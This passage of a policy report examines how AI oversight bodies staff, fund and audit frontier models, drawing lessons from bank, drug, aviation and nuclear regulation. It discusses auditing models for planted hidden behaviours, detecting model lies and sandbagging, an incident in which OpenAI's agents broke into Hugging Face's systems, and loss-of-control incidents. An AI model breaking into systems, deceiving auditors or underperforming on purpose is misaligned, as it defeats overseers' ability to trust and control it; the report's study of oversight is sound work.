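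These results weaken the assumption that an auditor with more access will always find more, but they don't show that an ordinary API is sufficient. The best techniques require control over the exact text the model receives, which a developer may not offer its customers. An office could request that control even if a developer refused to share the weights. The agent also used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could let the model continue raw text without a helper, it never tried. A more capable agent, or a skilled person, might get more out of white-box access than Haiku 4.5 did.

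Goyal and colleagues separated access from two other resources, the number of queries an auditor can make and the size of the small neural network that does the auditing. They trained such networks for three tasks and varied all three resources together:

- To estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, extra queries and a larger auditing network mattered more than access to the model's internals.
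- To detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question, access to internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, the first step into the model's internal layers was crucial, and further access added little.

When the networks had to recognise kinds of lies absent from their training, a larger network still helped, but more access sometimes did not. A developer that refuses to open up its model could therefore make up for this in some audits by allowing the auditor more queries, but not in an audit that checks whether the developer itself is cheating. Such an audit resembles the dust readings in Gujarat, where the reports looked plausible and only an independent measurement showed that they were false.

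The findings may not hold for the largest models. The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained, and the language models in the third had 24 to 72 billion parameters. The auditing networks also learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor often lacks. Another method might achieve more with the same access, so the results are a minimum for what each level of access allows.

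Access in practice can be much narrower than in any of these experiments. Goyal and colleagues describe how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report. More time or engineers would not have let them query the model.

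### Testing the auditors

An AI office could also use planted behaviours to run something close to Gujarat's repeat checks. It could secretly include a model with a known fault among those an auditor examines and see whether the auditor finds the fault. This would measure skill as well as honesty, and the office could link part of the auditor's fee to the result. The office could start with the models that Sheshadri and colleagues have published, but it would need new ones regularly because auditors would learn to recognise the old ones.

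The office would also get an estimate of its own detection rate, which formal models of inspection require but modelers usually have to make up. In *AuditBench*, the average detection rate across all tools was 22 percent on the hardest group of models and 51 percent on the easiest. These are close to the 20 and 50 percent used in the earlier worked example, so the inspection rates calculated there would barely change.

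Those rates would probably be wrong for a real frontier model. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour through narrow extra training, which can leave traces that make the behaviour easier to find than one that develops gradually. A real auditor might also have weeks to work and far better tools than their agent. An office could make its estimate more realistic by asking developers to plant faults in their own latest models, but it would have to trust the developers not to tell the auditors about them.

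## The record of regulators of banks, medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants

Finding a fault helps only if somebody then acts on it, and experiments rarely track that step. The older regulators have decades of records on both the faults officials found and what they did next. These records are weaker evidence about design than an experiment would be. Nobody assigned powers or budgets at random, several reforms often arrived together, and most inquiries begin after a disaster, when the investigators already know which warning mattered. The law professor and former Federal Reserve governor Tarullo adds, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, that studies of failed banks leave out every bank that good supervision saved.

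### Two sets of examiners for the same bank

American bank examiners do more than check whether a bank obeys the rules, because a bank can obey them and still become dangerous. International rules once required no capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, against credit lines of up to a year. Banks responded by offering many lines of just under a year, which complied with the rules but created more risk than regulators had expected. Examiners with access to a bank's records can notice this and press for a change, and each of the largest banks has a team of examiners that does so continuously. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on a required evaluation without making it safer.

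Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners in the United States have taken turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Because the bank can't choose who comes next, this rotation comes close to an experiment. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used it to compare the ratings each side gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010.

Federal and state examiners applied identical rules, but federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades. State examiners made slightly more of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The difference was largest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgment. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital, but their lending grew no faster or slower. Some banks evidently prepared for federal examinations, since their profits and bad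 loans began to change in the two quarters before.

State regulators' leniency seems to have done harm. For each standard deviation increase in the gap between its federal and state ratings, a bank was 40 percent more likely to get into severe trouble later. This result is less certain than the difference in ratings, because the rotation determined which regulator examined a bank and when, but not how lenient its state was.

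Agarwal and colleagues also found that state examiners were about 50 percent more lenient, relative to federal ones, for each standard deviation of extra local unemployment, presumably because they worried about local jobs and credit. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. Like the inspection game, these findings support spending on skill before hiring more examiners, though a unit with too few people to cover its developers would still need more.

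The worry about local jobs is directly relevant to the AI Office, which also has to promote European AI. The study gives reason to expect more leniency in a downturn, when a developer can most plausibly argue that a costly order would destroy jobs.

Alternating between examiners was also a poor substitute for the stricter one. Federal and state examiners had previously overseen these banks together, and when they began taking turns, ratings became more generous relative to those of similar banks whose oversight had not changed. If two AI authorities took turns examining a developer, the developer would have less paperwork, but the stricter authority would examine it only half as often.

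Nobody could run this study on AI developers, because it needed thousands of banks and a rating scale that every examiner used. An AI unit has a handful of developers to examine and no agreed scale for rating safety.

### Silicon Valley Bank and its 31 warnings

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Its main federal supervisor, the Federal Reserve (2023), published a review of its own conduct seven weeks later. According to the review, examiners had 31 open warnings against the bank when it failed, three times the average for similar banks.

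About a dozen of the warnings on the Federal Reserve's published list concerned computer systems, data and access controls such as passwords. Six concerned the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, and one concerned interest rates. The bank failed because of the last two problems. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and insurance did not cover 94 percent of its deposits, so those depositors had a strong reason to withdraw their money quickly. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, examiners noted in 2020, 2021 and 2022 that the bank had weaknesses in managing interest rate risk, but they issued no formal warning about them until November 2022.

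Their response was slow at every stage. Examiners kept rating the bank satisfactory overall while its assets grew from $71 billion to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. A new team for large banks took over in 2021 and considered a lower governance rating that autumn, but held back because the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. The downgrade came in August 2022. It should normally have led to an agreement on how the bank would fix its problems, but officials in several agencies were still drafting one when the bank failed almost seven months later.

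Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, although no written policy required this. The Fed's supervisory headcount also shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. The Fed's Board in Washington is supposed to catch weak supervision by the regional Reserve Banks, but from 2019 it rated the San Francisco staff's work on the relevant groups of banks "Strong" or "Effective" every year.

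Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review, which put part of the blame on looser rules and attitudes under his predecessor. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, had called for an independent inquiry and announced its first findings in September 2026 (Bowman (2026), in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). Campbell (2026), in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, reported that observers doubted the inquiry would be apolitical. Yet Bowman's account agrees with Barr's on the central point, that supervisors knew of the bank's major weaknesses and did not act appropriately. They knew at least nine months before the bank failed, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026).

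Tarullo thinks such failures will recur even under leaders who want strict supervision. Those leaders issue lists of priorities, and examiners protect their careers by sticking to them. An examiner who spends weeks on an unlisted danger risks a rebuke now, while the bank may not fail for years, if ever. Political pressure also discourages strict supervision. When the banking agencies proposed guidance on risky commercial property lending in 2006, members of Congress from both parties objected that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them with heavy losses on such loans. Outsiders also hear about excessive supervision because banks complain about it, but they rarely hear about weak supervision.

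He argues that supervision fails too often for a system that depends on it so heavily, not that it is useless. Most studies of broad samples of banks suggest that it has made them safer. He doubts that bonuses would help, because nobody can say which official caused a failure. He would rather have software search for unlisted dangers and have each superior record whether they accepted or rejected an examiner's concern. He also sees some value in deadlines for those decisions.

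An AI unit could easily adopt the deadlines and the written record. The EU's AI Office already has two weeks to decide what to do about an alert from its Scientific Panel, but the AI Act sets no such deadline for acting on findings by the Office's own officials. The staffing lesson is harder to apply. The Fed began to build its larger team only after the bank had crossed the $100 billion threshold, and by December 2022 the team had 15 of its 20 planned members. AI developers can change faster than this bank did, so a unit that waits for a new capability to appear before recruiting people who understand it will usually be late.

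### Fees and deadlines for new medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. Reviews were slow in the 1980s, mainly because the agency had too few reviewers. Under a 1992 law, companies pay a fee with each application, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines for either approving or rejecting the drug. It originally aimed to decide 90 percent of urgent applications within six months and 90 percent of standard ones within twelve months, later shortened to ten.

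The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs with a new active ingredient had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The fees paid for more reviewers just as the deadlines took effect, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed to the drop.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that after 1992, FDA approvals bunched in the last weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving the FDA's most serious type of warning.

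Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first figure is very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). FDA staff also challenged the data in a letter to the journal. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. This explains only part of the pattern, because the comparison group included drugs that took even longer. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

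Even if the deadlines caused harm, the faster reviews may have been worth it. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn led to the loss of no more than 56,000. The estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but it shows that slow regulation can also lead to deaths.

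An AI unit could use fees to hire staff without adopting tight deadlines. If it had to clear models before release, developers that release one every few weeks would press for a decision within days. Officials evaluating a model would find it harder than FDA reviewers do to justify a refusal at the deadline, because they have no equivalent to the FDA's standard for what a clinical trial is supposed to show. The FDA can risk displeasing any one company because many pay its fees, whereas New York's DIGIT will depend on fees from a few.

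### Boeing employees who worked for the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, and it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Since 2009, Boeing has chosen and managed its own employees who do this work. About 1,500 people at Boeing did it in the years of the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

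Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused new software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 described divided loyalties among the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. Some of them knew of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay that Boeing classed as potentially catastrophic. They did not tell the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

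The design also changed while the FAA was reviewing it. MCAS could originally move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees in 2016. Key FAA staff did not learn of the change, so they kept relying on an assessment of the weaker version. This part of the case is the most relevant to AI, because a developer can alter a model substantially after an evaluation, as DeepSeek did between V3 and R1. Requiring developers to report significant changes to whoever did the original test would address this problem.

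More FAA engineers would not have solved everything. The House committee also found that FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came five months after the first. As at Silicon Valley Bank, officials recognised a serious danger but responded too weakly.

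Some inquiries condemned delegation, but a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue, with improvements. U.S. airlines had an excellent safety record under the system, which is easy to overlook when investigating two crashes. Congress kept the system when it changed the law that December, but it required the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects and made it illegal to interfere with their work.

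AI developers already do most of their own testing, usually without an employee who owes a duty to the state. Appointing such employees would be cheaper than building a large government laboratory. It would work better if officials could choose and remove them, and if they could report to officials without going through a manager. They would still be more exposed to pressure from their employer than aviation engineers are, because they would often have to decide what the standard should be instead of checking a part against a detailed one.

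### Inspectors who work inside nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear power site in the United States. It started the programme in the late 1970s and expanded it after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Each plant must give these resident inspectors office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC normally moves inspectors to another site after seven years at most, to prevent close ties with the plant.

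Inspectors stationed at a plant can still fail to recognise a danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The General Accounting Office reported in 2004 that NRC staff, including inspectors at the site, had known about signs such as rust and acid deposits but had not understood what they meant. NRC officials had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, then agreed to wait until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they had wanted to limit the owner's financial losses.

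Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, found large differences in how many violations individual NRC inspectors detected. The sites where his model predicted more undetected violations also tended to have more serious incidents afterwards. This is evidence that who inspects a plant matters, but the study does not test whether inspectors should live near the plant or how often they should move.

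No good study seems to isolate the effect of the seven-year limit. The auditors in Gujarat had a three-year limit and still falsified readings for the plants that paid them. Rotating officials may keep friendships from becoming too close, but it leaves other incentives in place.

Placing two resident inspectors at each of six AI developers would take only twelve people, but what they learned about normal operation might be out of date within months, and much of the work happens on computers elsewhere. A nuclear reactor changes slowly enough that an inspector can spend years learning how it normally runs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules on access and unannounced visits would transfer more easily to AI than its seven-year term for resident inspectors. The EU already allows officials to request the access that a developer's employees have.

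### Officials who move to and from industry

All four regulators recruit from the industries they oversee and lose staff to them. People usually worry that an official who hopes for a job at a company will treat it gently. But an official might equally try to impress future employers by being demanding and skilful, so we need evidence to tell which effect is stronger.

The evidence on bank examiners mostly contradicts the simple fear that they go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues suggested that capture by the industry helped to explain why some states were lenient. In a later manuscript, they found no support for this. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were stricter, perhaps because those examiners were more able. Tarullo also cites research by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), who concluded from the careers of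 bank regulators that banks hire them for their expertise, especially when enforcement is intense, rather than to reward leniency.

The pattern is similar for lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively than colleagues who did not. It also found some evidence of the opposite among lawyers who went to Washington firms that defend clients against the SEC.

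The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from patent examination. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. Favours are harder to do in bank supervision, because bank examiners usually work in teams whose ratings other officials review, while a patent examiner often decides alone on an application from an identifiable future employer.

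An AI unit would probably be more like the patent office in one respect, because its evaluators could easily guess which of the few frontier developers might offer them their next job. But with so few developers, a long ban on working for them would put off many of the people the unit most needs. The evidence on banks and the SEC makes a blanket ban hard to justify. A narrower rule would stop officials from negotiating for a job with a developer while they are evaluating its models, and would have a second official review any decision in favour of a company that later hires the official who made it.

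## Staff, pay and outside experts in the AI units

The AI units recruit from the same small group of people as the developers, which pay far more. Technical workers at the leading developers can easily earn seven-figure pay packages, according to Transformer's September 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The AI Office was then advertising posts at $55,000 to $120,000 a year. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, or about $195,000, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

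### Staff and budgets

The AI Security Institute (AISI) employed about 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it had "roughly 100 employees," a figure that probably covers only the technical staff.

The British government has backed AISI with £360 million, which would last about six years at an estimated £60 million ($80 million) a year. That estimate follows from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which put CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*), enough for two more years at that rate.

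ABC News describes CAISI, which the US government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, as "tiny". If it spent as much per employee as AISI, its $10 million would support about 30 people. This estimate is crude because both units also pay for computing.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told ABC News that politicians might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hoped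 White House attention would bring it more money. A bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make the centre harder to reorganise, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

Published staff figures for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140 because they count different groups of staff. The larger figures cover the entire office, including its lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. When the Commission announced the office in May 2024, it planned for 140 people and still had to recruit about 80 of them (Kroet, 2024). The office had 100 people a year later and more than 125 by September 2025. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen,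 the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament in June 2026 that the office had more than 140.

Virkkunen added that more than 40 of the 140 worked in the AI safety unit, and that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. This is presumably the safety unit, counted at a different time or without some of its staff. More than 36 people are available for enforcement, since the office also has a unit for regulation and compliance.

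At the end of July the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). They may be among the 53 extra staff that the AI Office sought, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The office wanted those 53 to run centralised enforcement and a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out products under supervision, so many of them will probably work on AI products instead of models. In late September the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), so either the new staff had not yet arrived or most of them had gone to other units.

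| | AI Office | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 140 (June 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | "Tiny" (November 2026) |
| Technical staff | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit, plus some elsewhere (June 2026) | More than 100 (mid-2026) | Unclear |
| Budget | €46.5 million (reported in 2025) | About £60 million a year, before the £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year (November 2026) |
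| Pay | $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed (2025) | £65,000–145,000 for most technical offers (August 2026) | Subject to federal pay ceilings |
| Nationality | EU citizens, with rare exceptions | Almost any for technical posts | US citizens, if the post needs security clearance |
| Time to hire | Several months | Unclear, but candidates are used to about a week | Three to six months by the faster federal routes |

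These headcounts don't measure competence. A cybersecurity specialist may be excellent at testing whether a model can break into a network but not know how to tell whether it is underperforming on purpose. Evaluators' training and experience may matter more than their number, as with American bank examiners. Testing whether evaluators can find planted faults would measure their skill better than counting their degrees.

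A unit may also hire the wrong people. LawAI interviewed practitioners in government, industry, universities and nonprofits for *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how the United States could find experts in an emergency. The study concluded that government hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge applicants quickly, and that the government's existing AI teams are small, overextended and lack the range of skills a major crisis would require. These judgments come from interviews about crises and don't measure how well the teams do routine work.

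### Why AISI hired faster

British civil servants normally have to win their posts in fair and open competition, but the law allows exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule, that the people it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying. AISI's parent department argued that the team had to start quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

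The Civil Service Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals", according to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI could recruit a small number of people for particular types of role without open competition if it gave them technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored the results and later raised the number of exceptions the department could use. It publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

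This is the commission's account of its own success, and it includes no figures on how long hiring took. AISI still seems to choose carefully. For one technical management post in August 2026, applicants faced a screening interview, a take-home test and three more interviews, followed by security vetting. The exceptions give departments specialists only for a fixed period, so AISI may have to replace people just as they become most useful. In July 2026 AISI was looking for someone to lead its work on pay, including how to retain scarce experts.

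AISI also uses an allowance to pay more than civil service pay scales permit. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the advert for the August post, lists a base salary and a "technical allowance" for each grade. At the top grade the base is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395, so the allowance nearly doubles the salary. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base. The AI Office's rigid pay scales leave it much less room to supplement salaries, although its staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap in take-home pay.

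Nationality rules probably matter as much as money. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Its policy and administrative staff must meet stricter civil service rules. Some technical posts need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the United Kingdom, though the August advert specified five years. A researcher who moves from California can therefore join AISI but may have to wait before doing some of its most sensitive work.

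The AI Office generally hires only EU citizens and is under political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that few Europeans have the necessary skills and those who do often move to the United States or AI centres such as London and Paris. The Commission's hiring takes several months, and some applicants have taken other jobs while waiting.

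AISI started with £100 million, against €46.5 million for the AI Office, and its staff could concentrate on advanced models because they had no law to enforce. The AI Office has more than 100 responsibilities, so it has to fill many of its posts with lawyers and policy officials. AISI had all these advantages at once, so nobody can say how much each one helped. A government that can't match AISI's pay could still copy its hiring procedure and its openness to foreigners, which cost little.

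The two bodies also recruit from each other. Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for the AI Office's safety unit, and at least two people had moved in the opposite direction by September 2025. Higher pay at one unit may attract experts from another without increasing the number who work for governments.

AISI leads in hiring but has still had turnover among its senior staff. In May 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. By November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed that month's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Its recruitment page now lists Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, as its former chief scientist.

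### Two empty posts at the AI Office

The AI Office started work in June 2024 without a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) suggested that the Commission might announce both appointments that summer. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, would run the safety unit. He did not get the job, and the post stayed vacant until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, as Bertuzzi reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025).

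Finding a scientific adviser took even longer. The Commission first looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that the EU institutions were very unlikely to employ a suitable scientist already, and that the office would struggle to attract other experts without one. They pointed out that AISI had taken less than three months to hire people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier developers. Years spent at a developer are an imperfect measure of skill, and they create ties that make capture more likely. But researchers choosing between a government and a company presumably care who would lead them.

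The Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser on AI in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but it had still not appointed anyone by May 2025, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. The Commission preferred a European. EU rules allow it to employ people from outside the EU in some circumstances, so the obstacle to hiring one was partly political. In 2023 the American economist Fiona Scott Morton had withdrawn from a senior Commission post after President Emmanuel Macron of France and others objected to her nationality.

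The Commission eventually appointed Alessandro Abate, an Italian professor at Oxford who works on methods for verifying how complex systems behave. The appointment came as the EU began enforcing key parts of the Act, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Both posts were empty when developers' duties took effect in August 2025. Delescluse had a little over seven months to prepare for the start of enforcement, and Abate had almost no time.

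### How many people the AI Office needs

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to expand the enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech website. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. He wanted them in place before enforcement began. His figure covers two units, while the letter's starting figure of 36 seems to cover only one, so the two demands differ more in timing than in size.

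AI Founders argues that a team of 36 can only respond to complaints, and that a team even half the requested size could make systematic checks. It gives no calculation for this, and Transformer gives none for Voss's 200. The broader argument for more staff is the workload. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice, and the AI Office has to maintain a dialogue with them, evaluate models and answer alerts. Forty people in the safety unit amount to about one and a half per signatory. Many signatories probably don't build models with systemic risk, so the unit can concentrate on fewer companies than that ratio implies.

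Bank supervision offers a rough way to check the numbers. At the Federal Reserve's ratio of 15 to 20 people for each of the largest banks, a safety unit of 40 could cover two developers, and a team of 160 could cover eight to ten. By this standard, the think tanks' request is reasonable for an office that wants a dedicated team at each frontier developer, but too high for one that only investigates when something goes wrong. However, banks are much larger and more varied than most AI developers, and software may take over some of the reading that bank examiners did in 2014. The number of people an office needs depends heavily on how it intends to work, so neither 160 nor 200 can be judged without a plan for what they would do.

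### Borrowing experts

The AI Office can get some of the expertise it lacks from the Scientific Panel, which the Commission appointed in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*). Members serve renewable two-year terms. Their fields include testing models for dangerous abilities, cyberattacks, developers' own security and measuring computing power. No country may have more than three members, and the Commission preferred the underrepresented gender when candidates were equally qualified.

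Thirteen of the sixty members on the European Commission's list come from outside the EU, including two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one Chinese researcher. The panel gives the office access to people it would find hard to employ. It can also respond to events, as it did on 9 October 2026 with a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, and on how far people can still monitor those models. But most members have university jobs, so they can more easily advise on the design of an evaluation than spend a month carrying one out.

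American agencies have several ways to bring in outsiders temporarily. LawAI examined three promising ones and found a serious limit to each:

| Route | Advantage | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and the expert's employer can share the cost | Excludes staff of companies run for profit |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from companies | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
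| Schedule A appointment, an exception from normal hiring rules | Allows a wider range of work | No sharing of costs |

Even these routes routinely take three to six months. Security clearance can add several months for the Secret level and over a year for the highest levels, and only US citizens can obtain it. Past drug use may disqualify or discourage some applicants, which is a particular problem in Silicon Valley. In a crisis such as the theft of a model's weights, the government might need help within days.

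LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. LawAI argues that keeping hundreds of specialists permanently on competitive salaries would cost too much, and that people at the frontier of the technology have the most current knowledge. Cheaper measures include listing the experts agencies already employ and writing crisis clauses into contracts, so that an outside team stays on retainer and can start at once.

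A reserve would be least reliable in emergencies that involve a developer. Many of the best reservists would work for the company under investigation or one of its rivals, and LawAI expects employers to resist lending staff they need during a crisis. Contractors from nonprofits and research centres would be easier to call on, though they may know less about the company's internal systems. Short call-ups also would not help with routine supervision, which needs people who remember what a developer promised the year before.

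### Shares and other ties to developers

Many experts on frontier models own part of a company that builds them. In the United States, LawAI notes, stock options and similar interests can create a conflict under federal rules when an expert joins the government. Someone starting a new career may be willing to sell them, but few people would do so for a few weeks' work. Restrictions on later work can also last long after a short appointment ends. An agency could keep experts away from cases about companies they own shares in, but someone with shares in OpenAI also gains if officials are hard on a competitor such as Anthropic.

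Selling a stake in an AI developer to stay independent can be very expensive. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic's value was about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, when The New York Times interviewed Hogarth in May 2026, looked like it could soon reach $900 billion. He said that he had a mortgage and that selling "wasn't a trivial decision". Governments can't count on many people making the same choice, and a rule requiring such sales will favour candidates who never worked for a successful developer.

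The EU's panel avoids the most direct conflicts of interest. The Commission describes the panel's members as working in universities, bodies linked to the public sector, independent research and civil society, not for developers. Members have signed declarations of commitment and confidentiality, and the Commission publishes their biographies and declarations of interest. Before appointing a member to evaluate a particular model, the Commission must also apply the independence test in its implementing regulation.

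Declarations work best for money and employment, but people in a small field have other connections. Panel member Markus Anderljung was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and some of his co-authors worked for developers. Yoshua Bengio sits on both the panel and AISI's advisory board. Neither connection is improper, and a panel that excluded everyone with such connections would know much less about frontier models.

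Abate's position is more awkward. He is the AI Office's new lead scientific adviser, but the Commission's web page listing panel members, last updated on 5 November 2026, still includes him. If he remains an active member, he could vote to send the office an alert and then advise it on how to respond. The list may be out of date, and one vote in sixty would rarely decide the outcome. But the panel is supposed to give the office an outside view, and the Commission could protect that with almost no downside by requiring members to leave the panel when they join the office.

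## What government testing of AI models has shown

AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees to give them access. AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it began working with Microsoft on tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards. Its voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI began earlier. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

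These agreements matter most for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Testers can download open models without permission. In 2026 AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that could test only open models would learn about new abilities several months late.

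### From access to a published result

AISI often receives a model shortly before launch. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November, so it had four days to respond to anything AISI found on the last day of testing.

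AISI has much more access to models than a customer does. Developers let it switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. For at least some of its work, it can also read a model's full written reasoning, which METR could not do when it tested o3. AISI doesn't need the model's weights for either kind of access.

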